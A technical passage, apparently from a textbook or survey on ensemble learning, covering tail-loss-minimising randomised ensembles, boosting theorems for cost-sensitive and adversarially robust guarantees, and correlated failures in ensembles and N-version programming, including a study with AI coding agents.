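An opponent who can put all the weight on one example is very demanding, and one mislabelled example is enough to defeat the method. Tail loss, the average over the worst fraction α, puts a cap on the weights. For losses ℓ_1, …, ℓ_n on n examples,

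α-CVaR = max_w Σ w_i ℓ_i, where the weights sum to 1 and each w_i lies between 0 and 1/(αn)

When α = 1, the cap forces equal weights and the worst reweighting gives the average loss, while setting α = 1/n effectively removes the cap and gives the largest single loss.

Under 0/1 loss, where every mistake has a loss of 1, the cap gives the earlier formula min(1, R/α) for a deterministic classifier. Each of its nR mistakes can carry a weight of at most 1/(αn), so the opponent can put a total weight of R/α on them, or all the weight if R/α exceeds 1. Minimising average error therefore also minimises tail loss.

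The result depends on counting all mistakes equally. With the unequal costs in the fraud example, the detector had an average loss of €0.21 per payment and a tail loss of €1,630 at α = 0.01%. A version that catches 40 more takeovers but raises 32,000 more false alarms would have a higher average loss, €0.29, but a lower tail loss, €890. A bank that knows its costs can therefore reduce its tail loss with an ordinary deterministic classifier.

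### What randomising changes

A randomised ensemble draws one member for each prediction. Its expected loss on an example is the total probability of the members that get it wrong, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The opponent still can't put more than 1/(αn) on any example, so the tail loss is at most R/α, and never more than 1. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a randomised classifier never has a higher tail loss than a deterministic one with the same average error, and can have a much lower one.

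Their example has five models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs, with at most one model wrong on any input. At α = 10%, drawing a model at random gives a tail loss of 0.2, while always using the same model gives a tail loss of 1. The average error is 10% either way.

The arithmetic is right, but a majority vote of the same five models would do better than both. The models' mistakes cover 5 × 10% = 50% of the inputs, with one wrong model on each. The vote is therefore four to one at worst and makes no errors. The comparison changes if the same number of mistakes falls on fewer inputs.

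| Where the five models are wrong | Majority vote: average error | Majority vote: tail loss, α = 10% | Random draw: average error | Random draw: tail loss, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model wrong on each of 50% of inputs | 0% | 0 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Three models wrong on each of 16.7% of inputs | 16.7% | 1 | 10% | 0.6 |
| All five wrong on the same 10% of inputs | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |

The random draw does better only in the middle row, where most members are wrong but some are right. If all of them are wrong, neither method helps.

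Randomising also leaves the expected number of failures unchanged. On 1,000 inputs, a single original model makes 100 mistakes, and the random draw makes 100 on average, spread over the 500 inputs where some model is wrong. A bank that pays for every failure therefore saves nothing on average by randomising. The formula for tail loss averages over the draws before the opponent picks the worst inputs. If the opponent could pick them afterwards, nearly all of the worst 100 would be mistakes, and the expected tail loss would be about 0.96 instead of 0.2.

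The choice between a fixed model and a random draw can matter to the people being classified. A lender that assesses the same customers every year with one fixed model may wrongly refuse the same 10% each time. With the random draw, half of the customers each face a 20% chance of a wrong refusal each year, which may be fairer if repeated refusals do the most harm.

But randomising can be harmful when someone needs only one success. Zhai and colleagues warn that people could resubmit a credit-card application until a randomised model approves it. Suppose the inputs in their five-model example are fraudulent payments and a thief can submit each one ten times. A payment that gets past one of the five models is approved at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. About 45% of the frauds then succeed, compared with 10% under one fixed model.

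Randomised predictions can also easily reduce tail loss without being useful. With two labels, a coin toss is wrong half the time on every input, so its tail loss is 0.5 for every α. This is lower than the fraud detector's tail loss, which is 1 when α = 0.01% and all mistakes count equally. A low tail loss is therefore little evidence that a classifier is good unless its average error is also known.

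### α-LPBoost and its guarantee

Zhai and colleagues adapt LPBoost to choose the probabilities of the members. Demiriz, Bennett and Shawe-Taylor (2002), in *Linear Programming Boosting via Column Generation*, developed LPBoost to find vote weights by linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. LPBoost recomputes all the vote weights whenever a new base classifier is added, whereas AdaBoost fixes each classifier's weight when it adds it. LPBoost's solutions give many classifiers zero weight. *Boosting Revisited* (2025) takes up the same approach as a better-grounded alternative to the greedy, one-step-at-a-time updates of AdaBoost and XGBoost.

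Let λ_t be the probability of drawing model t, and let c_i be the total probability of the models that get example i right. The adapted method, α-LPBoost, picks the λ_t and a target ρ to maximise

ρ − (1/(αn)) Σ max(0, ρ − c_i)

This expression takes the target ρ and subtracts a penalty for every example whose c_i is below ρ. At the best ρ, it equals the average of c_i over the worst fraction α of examples, which is one minus the tail loss. In the five-model example, c_i is 0.8 on half the inputs and 1 on the rest. The best target is 0.8, which every example meets, so the tail loss is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

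By the minimax theorem, the same program has a second form in which the opponent, whose weights are capped, looks for a weighting of the data that is hard for all the existing models. Training alternates between the two players.

1. Train a model on equally weighted examples and record its mistakes.
2. Find the weighting, with no weight above 1/(αn), on which the best existing model has the highest error.
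3. Train a new model on that weighting, and return to step 2 until there are T models.
4. Choose the probabilities λ_t that minimise tail loss on a validation set, which is labelled data set aside from training.

The guarantee assumes a learner that returns a model with weighted error at most g for every weighting of the training data. Zhai and colleagues call this an "unfair learner" because it bounds only the average error, not how the errors are spread. The weak learner of classical boosting has g = 1/2 − γ. With a term that keeps the weights from becoming too concentrated, α-LPBoost reaches a training tail loss of at most g + δ once the number of models, T, is at least the larger of 32 ln(1/α)/δ² and 8/δ. For α = 10% and δ = 0.1, that is about 7,400 models. Without the extra term, some problems need a number of models proportional to 1/α.

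Changing α would require retraining all the models, so Zhai and colleagues also propose α-AdaLPBoost. It trains one set of models, weighting each example in proportion to exp(η × the number of earlier models that got it wrong), where η is a fixed step size. Only the last step, which chooses the λ_t, depends on α. They prove that even drawing all the models with equal probability keeps the training tail loss at or below g + δ when T is at least ln(n)/(2δ²). For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.1, this is 541 models.

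This second guarantee is stronger than a bound on tail loss because it limits the share of models that are wrong on each training example to at most g + δ. If g + δ is below 1/2, a majority vote of the same models gets every training example right, so randomising is unnecessary on the training set. If g + δ is 1/2 or more and there are two labels, a coin toss has as good a guarantee. With more labels, a guarantee of 1/2 or more can still be better than guessing, since guessing among ten labels is wrong 90% of the time.

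Both guarantees also apply only to training data. A large neural network can often fit every training example on its own, in which case its training tail loss is zero before boosting starts. Zhai and colleagues mention a bound for new data based on VC dimension, but it gets worse as the number of models grows, and they leave a margin-based bound to future work.

### Four datasets, 50 or 100 networks

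Zhai and colleagues tested α-AdaLPBoost on four datasets. COMPAS contains criminal records used to predict reoffending. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task was to recognise blond hair. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are image collections with 10 and 100 classes. They trained 100 neural networks each for COMPAS and CIFAR-10, and 50 each for CelebA and CIFAR-100. To save time, they briefly trained one network in the ordinary way, then started every ensemble member from it and drew training examples in proportion to the boosting weights. They ran every experiment five times.

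The experiments compared the test tail loss of α-AdaLPBoost, a single ordinary network, and an equal-probability draw from the boosted networks across values of α. For small α, α-AdaLPBoost's loss was close to that of the equal-probability draw and far below that of the single network. For large α, it put almost all the probability on the first, ordinarily trained network and matched the single network's loss. Across the plotted range, its loss stayed close to the lower of the other two.

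The improvement came with somewhat lower average accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the equal-probability draw had a higher average error than the single network, and α-AdaLPBoost's was mostly between the two. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles improve the tail by lowering accuracy on examples from the majority group. Most of the gain came from the first 30 models, which took three to six times as long to train as one network.

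The theory can account for only part of this. Setting aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation left 45,000 for training, so with 100 models the guarantee has δ ≈ 0.23. With the 50 models used on CIFAR-100, δ ≈ 0.33. More importantly, a single network's tail loss is min(1, R/α), and any random draw with the same average error has a tail loss no higher than that. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of boosting from the effect of randomising. The experiments don't include a random draw from networks trained without boosting, which is needed to separate the two effects, or a majority vote of the boosted networks, which would show whether randomising was needed at all.

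### Other limits on the opponent

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) generalises this game. It looks for a model with the lowest loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set, usually the distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles*, show that many familiar methods fit this description. A set containing only the original weights gives ordinary training. The set of all weightings gives the game for the smallest margin, and capping each weight at 1/(αn) gives tail loss. In Group DRO, the set contains one distribution for each named group, so the opponent chooses the group with the highest error.

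The negative result for deterministic classifiers also holds for many of these sets. Weihua Hu and co-authors proved in 2018 that, under 0/1 loss, minimising average error also minimises the worst loss over any set defined by an f-divergence. The f-divergences are a broad family of measures of how far the new weights are from the old. They treat all examples alike, so the worst loss depends only on the number of mistakes.

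This result does not apply to group DRO, because its groups are fixed in advance. Two deterministic classifiers with the same average error can have very different error rates on one group, such as account takeovers. Tail loss is an upper bound on the error of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, because the opponent can spread all the weight evenly over that group. But Zhai and colleagues note that this bound is loose, and that the model with the lowest tail loss may not have the lowest worst-group error.

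Gupta and colleagues also show that, with two labels, the vote's worst-case loss is at most twice that of the random draw over the same set of weightings. If all weightings are allowed, the vote's worst-case loss is 0 when the random draw's is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. This repeats the minimax argument for boosting.

Their algorithms follow the same pattern as boosting. In each round, they compute a weighting from the allowed set on which the current ensemble does badly, train a new model on it, and add the model with a suitable probability. One version, RAI-FW, shrinks the existing probabilities slightly to make room for the new model's. Three to five small networks were usually enough. The table gives average and worst-class error in percent, over three runs.

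| Method | Weightings considered | CIFAR-10: average / worst class | CIFAR-100: average / worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | original weights | 11.4 / 27.0 | 27.1 / 66.0 |
| AdaBoost | AdaBoost's own | 12.0 / 28.7 | 28.1 / 72.2 |
| RAI-FW | near the original weights | 10.9 / 23.4 | 27.5 / 63.8 |
| Single network, Group DRO | one class at a time | 11.2 / 21.7 | 27.3 / 57.0 |
| RAI-FW | one class at a time | 11.4 / 20.3 | 27.9 / 52.9 |

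Ordinary AdaBoost increased the error on the worst class in both datasets, so giving more weight to the hardest examples is evidently different from giving more weight to the hardest class. The increase was even larger on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, where the error rose from 33.6% to 40.6%. AdaBoost helped only on COMPAS, where the worst-group error fell from 34.6% to 32.6%.

The table also shows how much the choice of weightings matters. A single network trained with named classes had a lower worst-class error than the RAI-FW ensemble trained without them, and an RAI-FW ensemble trained with named classes had the lowest of the three. Using larger networks also helped. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network 10 to 15 times as large had a worst-class error of 21.3%, compared with 23.4% for the small ensemble, and an RAI-FW ensemble of such large networks reached 15.4%.

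The group information can be incomplete. Gupta and colleagues gave the algorithms only the broader category, out of 20, that each CIFAR-100 class belonged to. With the two kinds of limit combined, RAI-FW had a worst-class error of 58.9%, compared with 64.0% for the single network with Group DRO. In all these games, the opponent can only reweight the training examples. Gupta and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding altered copies of the inputs to the set, which would let the opponent change the loss on an example as well as its weight.

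## Theorems on boosting guarantees other than average error

In classical boosting, the weak learner's only guarantee is a weighted error below one half. A bank detecting fraud may care more about limiting false alarms, or about predictions that stay the same when a thief slightly changes the transaction amount. Boosting can amplify some of these guarantees but not others. Theorists have worked out which ones it can amplify for separate limits on false positives and false negatives, and for limits on robust error.

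### Separate limits on false positives and false negatives

In fraud detection, a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a missed fraud. A classifier's error vector (e₁, e₂) gives the false positives and false negatives as shares of all inputs, so e₁ + e₂ is the average error. For the hypothetical fraud detector, which misses 24% of fraud, the vector is (0.162%, 0.038%).

Suppose that on every weighting of the data, a learner returns a classifier with an error vector of at most (z₁, z₂). Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues proved in *Of Dice and Games* (2024) that boosting can turn such a learner into one with arbitrarily small error exactly when √z₁ + √z₂ < 1. Otherwise, guessing labels with a biased coin can meet both limits, and no combination of such guesses makes a good classifier.

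The condition comes from a short calculation. Let fraud carry a share q of the total weight, and let a coin answer "fraud" with probability p, whatever the payment looks like. The coin's error vector is (p(1 − q), (1 − p)q). A learner can estimate q from its sample and then choose p. To meet both limits, p must be at most z₁/(1 − q) and at least 1 − z₂/q, and such a p exists if

z₁/(1 − q) + z₂/q ≥ 1

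The left side is smallest at q = √z₂/(√z₁ + √z₂), where it equals (√z₁ + √z₂)². The coin therefore meets the limits on every weighting if and only if √z₁ + √z₂ is at least 1.

The limits (0.25, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.4) both allow a total error of 0.5, so neither gives an edge in the classical sense. If a fraction q of cases are fraud, a coin that answers "fraud" with probability q has both errors equal to q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1/4. The coin therefore meets the limits (0.25, 0.25), so those limits are not boostable.

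For the limits (0.1, 0.4), the square roots add up to 0.95, which is less than 1, so the limits are boostable. A coin does worst when fraud has two thirds of the weight. Under that weighting, a classifier must flag at most 30% of the legitimate payments and at least 40% of the frauds. A coin flags both equally often, so a learner that meets these limits must be getting some information from the payments.

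The booster uses that information by assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake, say 2/3 for a false alarm and 1/3 for a missed fraud. The learner's average penalty is then at most 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.2 on every weighting. The lowest average penalty that random guessing can guarantee is 2/9 ≈ 0.222, by answering "fraud" one time in three. The gap of 0.022 between the two replaces the edge γ.

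In each round, the algorithm multiplies the weight of every missed fraud by e^(η/3) and of every false alarm by e^(2η/3), where η is a small step size. After about 18 ln(n)/γ² rounds, the average cost on each of the n training examples is below 2/9. Fewer than a third of the base classifiers then flag each legitimate training payment, and more than a third flag each fraudulent one. The final classifier therefore flags a payment when more than a third of its members do. A majority vote could miss a fraud that only 40% of them flag. Because the gap γ is so small, 10,000 examples would take about 336,000 rounds.

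### Guarantees that vary with the weighting

A learner may do well on false alarms under some weightings and on missed fraud under others. In *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026) represent such a guarantee as a set Z of allowed error vectors. On every weighting, the classifier's error vector must be at or below some member of Z, which can differ between weightings. Ordinary weak learning is the special case where Z contains every vector with z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/2 − γ.

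Z is boostable if a single pair of costs gives every vector in Z a lower total cost than the best coin. If the costs w₁ and w₂ sum to 1, the condition is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ < w₁w₂ for every vector (z₁, z₂) in Z or on its boundary. Geometrically, the convex hull of Z (the set of all weighted averages of its vectors) must not touch the region where √z₁ + √z₂ ≥ 1. If it does touch that region, a learner that only tosses coins satisfies the guarantee, so with two labels every guarantee is either boostable or achievable by tossing coins.

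The set {(0.1, 0.4), (0.05, 0.5)} is boostable, although its second vector allows a total error of 0.55, which is worse than a fair coin. Under the earlier costs, both vectors have a cost of 0.2.

A learner with the guarantee {(0, 0.5), (0.5, 0)} always avoids one kind of mistake entirely and keeps the other to at most half of the total weight. Either vector alone would be boostable, since √0 + √0.5 ≈ 0.71, which is less than 1. But a learner can satisfy the combined guarantee by giving every payment whichever label carries more weight. It approves everything when most of the weight is on legitimate payments, which raises no false alarms, and flags everything when most is on fraud, which misses none. The average of the two vectors is (0.25, 0.25), the same as the coin achieved.

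Bressan and colleagues also give an adaptive algorithm that does not need Z as an input. It starts with equal costs and checks whether each new base classifier beats the best coin by a large enough margin. If one doesn't, its error vector shows whether the cost of a false alarm should go up or down, and the algorithm halves the remaining search range. Suppose the base classifiers all have the vector (0.1, 0.4). At equal costs, their cost is 0.25, the same as the coin's, so the algorithm raises the cost of a false alarm to 3/4. Their cost is then 0.175 against the coin's 0.1875, which is enough for boosting to work. The search multiplies the number of calls to the weak learner by a factor of order ln(1/γ).

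With more than two labels, some guarantees are only partly boostable. For k labels and equal costs, there are thresholds at 1/2, 2/3, and so on up to (k − 1)/k, and boosting can bring the error down to the next lower threshold but not always past it. With three labels, a weighted error of 0.6 is better than the 2/3 error of random guessing. But the learner might only rule out one label for each input and then choose at random between the other two. In that case, no booster can get the error below 1/2. Bressan and colleagues extend these thresholds to unequal costs.

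These theorems allow boosting to use a wider range of weak learners, but they still guarantee only a low average error. Like the classical bounds, they therefore guarantee little about the error on a rare class such as fraud.

### Robust learning by voting

Low robust error is harder to learn than low average error, even for simple classes of classifiers. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows this with a class of VC dimension 1, the lowest that allows any choice of labels. Every classifier in the class correctly labels all the natural inputs +1 but wrongly labels a few isolated points, called holes, −1. Each hole is within the perturbation radius r of some natural input, so an adversary can move that input into the hole.

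A learner that must return one classifier from the class can reject those with holes near its training examples, but it can't tell which of the rest have holes near inputs it has not seen. For any number of training examples, Montasser and colleagues construct such a class and a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust error. They then combine these classes into a single class for which no amount of data is enough.

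Voting avoids the problem. No two classifiers in the construction share a hole, so at least two of any three answer +1 at every point. Their majority vote therefore has no holes, but it is not in the class. Learning theorists call a method "improper" if it may return a classifier from outside the class it is learning.

Montasser and colleagues prove that improper learning works for every class with a finite VC dimension d and every set of allowed changes. Boosting is the core of the proof:

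1. Take every allowed change to every training example, and give it the original example's label.
2. List the classifiers that result from fitting small subsets of the training examples, each of a size proportional to d. The fit must be robust, with the right answer on every allowed change to those examples.
3. Sort the altered inputs into groups on which exactly the same listed classifiers are right, and keep one input from each group. This leaves a finite set.
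4. Boost on that set and take a majority vote.

Boosting works because, for any weighting of the finite set, some classifier on the list has a weighted error below 1/3. Any classifier that is correct on a few well-chosen altered inputs meets this bound, and robustly fitting the original examples behind those inputs produces such a classifier. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the set's size, for every allowed change to every training example, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct.

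This is the game from the previous section with a stronger opponent, who can put weight on both the examples and altered copies of them. The guarantee extends to new inputs, where the number of training examples for a robust error of ε is of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, and d* is the VC dimension with the roles of classifiers and inputs swapped. For linear classifiers d* is proportional to d, but in general the best upper bound on d* is about 2^(d+1).

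The method is impractical as it stands. With d = d* = 10 and 10,000 training examples, the proof's upper bound on the size of the finite set has 387 digits. The theorem shows that the training data contain enough information but gives no feasible way to extract it. It also assumes a procedure that can fit small sets of examples robustly, which is hard when the classifiers are neural networks.

### Boosting a learner that is robust on a tenth of inputs

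If a learner's robust error stays a fixed amount below one half on every weighting of the examples, ordinary boosting with a majority vote will reduce that error further. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) study the case where the learner is robust on only a small share β of the inputs, such as 10%. A majority vote does not help here, because 90% of the members may be easy to attack on any given input.

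Their algorithm, β-RoBoost, instead looks for a member that is reliable on the input at hand. The learner must satisfy two conditions on every distribution it receives. Its classifier must have a low ordinary error, and on at least a share β of inputs it must give the same answer to everything within 2r, twice the perturbation radius. Training then goes as follows:

1. Train a classifier on a sample from the original distribution.
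2. Draw new examples, keeping only those on which none of the classifiers so far is robust at radius 2r.
3. Train the next classifier on these examples, and return to step 2.

To classify an input z, which an adversary may have altered, the algorithm goes through the classifiers in order. It returns the label from the first one that assigns the same label to every point within distance r of z.

The radius doubles because the algorithm receives z, not the original input x, which could be anywhere within r of z. If a classifier's answer is constant within r of z, the classifier gives the same answer on x, so its answer on z is right whenever its answer on x is right. For this test to succeed wherever the adversary moves x, the answer must be constant within r of every point the adversary can reach, and therefore within 2r of x. If a thief can change the amount by up to €50, the learner must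 produce answers that stay constant over changes of up to €100.

Each round leaves uncovered at most a fraction 1 − β of the inputs that were uncovered before it, so after T rounds at most (1 − β)^T remain. For a target robust error of ε, T = ln(2/ε)/β rounds are enough. With β = 10% and ε = 10%, that is 30 rounds, after which about 4% of inputs remain uncovered. The classifiers can also be wrong on inputs they cover, so the theorem requires an ordinary error of at most βε/2 in each round, here 0.5%. These mistakes add at most 5%, which keeps the total robust error below 10%. Training can require up to 1,200 times as many examples as the learner needs for one round.

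A second layer of ordinary boosting makes the requirement on ordinary error independent of the target robust error. Each first-layer cascade only has to reach a robust error of 1/3, and a majority vote of several cascades then lowers the robust error to the target. The ordinary error may then be as high as β/6, or about 1.7% for β = 10%.

Robustness at radius r is not enough, even though the final classifier needs no more than that. Blum and colleagues give a counterexample with infinitely many pairs of points, one labelled +1 and the other −1. An adversary can reach the midpoint of each pair from either point, but only one point in each pair ever occurs as a natural input. A learner that labels the end points correctly and tosses a coin at each midpoint makes no errors on natural inputs and is robust at radius r on half of them, on average. But the coin tosses contain no information about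 which end point occurs in pairs missing from the sample, and no algorithm can reliably get the robust error below 1/2 from any finite sample. At radius 2r the same learner is robust nowhere, because each point's neighbourhood includes its oppositely labelled partner.

The condition at radius 2r is also necessary. Suppose a two-label classifier has a robust error of at most ε at radius r, with ε below 1/4. Among the inputs on which it is robust, one label is at least as common as the other. Extending that label to everything within 2r of the inputs that receive it gives a new classifier that is robust at radius 2r on at least (1 − ε)/2 of the inputs and has an ordinary error of at most 2ε. A robust learner at radius r can therefore be turned into a barely robust learner at radius 2r.

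### How demanding is a guarantee on every weighting?

All these theorems amplify a guarantee that the weak learner already has on every weighting it might receive. The booster combines partial successes on different inputs, and it makes no progress if the learner does no better than guessing on some difficult part of the data. In the theorems on error vectors, a guarantee can be boosted exactly when a coin cannot achieve it.

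Identical payments with contradictory labels break this assumption, just as they rule out an ordinary edge. For robust error, similar payments with different labels can break it too. If an honest payment of €480 and a theft of €530 differ only in the amount, changes of up to €50 can turn both into a payment of €505, so no classifier can be robustly right on both. The theorem on barely robust learners requires a correct labelling with zero robust error, so it assumes that such pairs never occur. Montasser and colleagues also have a version that competes with the best classifier in the class when none is perfect, but it needs on the order of 1/ε² examples instead of 1/ε.

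Success on the original data is weak evidence that a learner will keep its guarantee in later rounds. Blum and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which the best robust accuracy in early 2022 was about 66% for CIFAR-10 and 38% for ImageNet. Both figures are far above 10%, but they measure robustness at radius r on the whole test set, while the theorem requires robustness at radius 2r on the examples where every earlier network failed. Blum and colleagues suggest testing whether existing training methods achieve this, but they did not test it themselves.

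A small decline from round to round can stop progress. Suppose the first network is robust at 2r on 10% of inputs, the second on 5% of the rest, the third on 2.5% of what remains, and so on. The cascade never covers more than 19% of the inputs, however many networks it has. With 10% in every round, it would cover 19% after two rounds.

A learner can also meet the conditions without being useful. With a target of 10%, β-RoBoost would accept the approve-everything rule in the first round, because the rule never changes its answer and is wrong on few payments. The algorithm would then stop, because no inputs would be left to cover. To get a meaningful guarantee, the bank would have to train and measure error on a distribution in which fraud is common, for example half of all payments.

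## Shared failures among the members of an ensemble

The boosting theorems assume a weak learner that does better than guessing wherever the earlier members failed. Bagging, random forests and deep ensembles have no such guarantee and rely on chance to spread their members' mistakes over different inputs. Voting helps them less the more often their members fail on the same inputs.

### Condorcet's argument and the factor of two

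The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for voting in 1785. If jurors err independently, each with the same probability below one half, a larger jury is less likely to reach a wrong majority. When each juror is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 35% of the time in a jury of three, about 25% in a jury of 11, and 2% in a jury of 101.

Without independence, a vote can be worse than its members. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) starts from the bound that any ensemble's vote has at most twice the average error of its members. To derive it, let W be the share of the vote that is wrong on a given input. The average of W over all inputs is the average member's error, and the vote can only be wrong where W is at least 1/2. If such inputs make up a share s of the total, they contribute at least s/2 to the average of W, so s is at most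 twice the average member's error. The vote's error is at most s, so the same bound applies to it.

Some contrived ensembles reach this limit. In one example with 101 classifiers, 50 are never wrong and the other 51 are all wrong on the same 2% of inputs. The classifiers err on 1.01% of inputs on average, while their majority vote errs on 2%. The average voting margin is 0.98, so an ensemble can reach the limit even when its average margin is high.

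Theisen and colleagues exclude these ensembles with a condition they call competence. For every t between 0 and 1/2, inputs with W between t and 1/2 must be at least as common as inputs with W between 1/2 and 1 − t, so narrowly correct votes must be at least as common as narrowly wrong ones. A competent ensemble's vote is never worse than its average member. On held-out data, nearly all their ensembles met the condition, and the small violations on two text tasks may be noise.

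The ratio r of the members' disagreement rate to their average error bounds how much a vote helps. The disagreement rate is the chance that two randomly drawn members give different answers to the same input. In a competent ensemble with two labels, voting removes at least a fraction r − 1 of the average error and at most a fraction r. If the average error is 10% and the disagreement rate is 15%, r is 1.5 and the vote errs on at most 5% of inputs. If the disagreement rate is only 3%, the vote errs on at least 7%. With ten labels, the lower bound guarantees an improvement only when r exceeds 1.44.

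In experiments, the relative improvement rose almost linearly with this ratio, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. Neural networks large enough to fit every training example tended to have low ratios. For example, in ensembles of 25 BERT language models trained on seven text tasks, the ratio was always below 1 and voting helped little. Random forests kept their advantage, because a tree stops growing once it fits its training data.

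### How hard each input is

The disagreement ratio is an average over all inputs, so it can hide a small region where every member fails. In 1985, David Eckhardt and Larry Lee described such regions for computer programs with a difficulty function, θ(x), and their argument also holds for classifiers. For an ensemble, θ(x) is the chance that a randomly trained member is wrong on input x. The randomness comes from each network's starting point in a deep ensemble, and from the sampling of the training set in bagging.

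If we train two members separately, each is wrong on a fixed input x with probability θ(x), independently of the other. Both are therefore wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(two fail) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ

The first term is what we would get if failures were independent across inputs. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, even members that never influence each other during training will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

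Suppose each member of an ensemble errs with probability 1 on 0.1% of inputs and 0.01 on the rest, and that members err independently on any given input. Each member then errs on 1.10% of all inputs, and two members fail together on 0.110%, about nine times the 0.012% expected if their errors were independent across all inputs.

| Members voting | Error if failures were independent | Actual error |
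|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 1.10% |
| 3 | 0.036% | 0.130% |
| 5 | 0.0013% | 0.101% |
| 101 | practically 0 | 0.100% |

Adding members cannot reduce the ensemble's error below 0.1%. The hard inputs cause 9% of a single member's errors but 99% of the errors of a five-member vote. Yet the ensemble does very well on the disagreement ratio, at 1.8, and a large vote removes 91% of the average member's error. The members also all agree on the hard inputs, so disagreement cannot be used to detect errors there.

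Voting can also increase the error in a hard region. Suppose θ is 0.6 on the hard inputs instead of 1. A single member gets 60% of them wrong, a majority of three gets 65% wrong, and a majority of 101 gets about 98% wrong. This is Condorcet's argument applied to voters who are each more likely to be wrong than right. Over all inputs, the average error still falls from 1.06% with one member to about 0.10% with 101, because the vote corrects nearly every mistake elsewhere. With very many members, the vote is wrong on the inputs where θ exceeds 1/2 and right on those where it is lower.

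A single classifier's error rate on a group does not determine how voting will change that rate. The fraud detector in the running example misses 80% of account takeovers. If θ is 0.8 for every takeover, a vote among many retrained detectors will miss nearly all of them. If θ is 1 for 80% of takeovers and 0 for the rest, voting changes nothing. If θ is 1 for 70% and 1/3 for the other 30%, voting reduces the misses from 80% to about 70%. To tell these cases apart, the bank would have to train several detectors and compare their mistakes payment by payment.

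### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Eckhardt and Lee's theory was about N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a direct test of that assumption.

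Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, without discussing the task with each other. Each program produced 241 yes/no results in deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

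The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their separate failure rates would predict only about 127 such inputs if failures were independent. Four or more programs failed together on 361 inputs, which should practically never happen by chance. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, against an expected two.

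Some of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics of the task. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Others did not allow for three points lying on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the difficulty function describes this variation.

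Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students rejected the conclusion. They blamed what Avizienis called a "casual programming process" and too little testing, and said their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the Los Angeles studies had not tested independence. Those studies had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs, carried out by a group that included one of the critics, did test independence and also rejected it.

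The critics also objected to counting every joint failure, because a voter returns a wrong answer only if the failing programs give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. The objection does not apply when there are only two labels, because each input then has only one possible wrong answer.

Voting still helps. In the same experiment, a single program failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. Independent failures would have given about one. Assuming independence without evidence is dangerous, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that gathering this evidence is infeasible for very reliable programs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence predicts one joint failure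 in ten billion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to check that.

### Forcing the members to differ

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller pointed out that developers need not leave diversity to chance. If two members come from different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E θ_A · E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

When two members come from different methods, A and B, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the two fail together less often than independence predicts. In the numerical example, if three methods each always fail on a different 0.1% of inputs, a vote of one member from each errs on 0.036% of inputs. This is the same as under independence, compared with 0.130% for three members of the same kind.

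This works only if different inputs are hard for different methods. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and test programs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 115. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

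Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. But one bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote removes any mistake that only one member makes. The remaining failures fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. To check whether three points fit inside a given circle, many programs drew the circle through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

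On those inputs, θ is about 18/48, or 37.5%, and 31% of all groups of three contain at least two of the faulty programs. In larger groups, the correct programs would outvote the faulty ones. If 60% of the programs had made the mistake, the majority vote of a larger group would almost certainly have been wrong.

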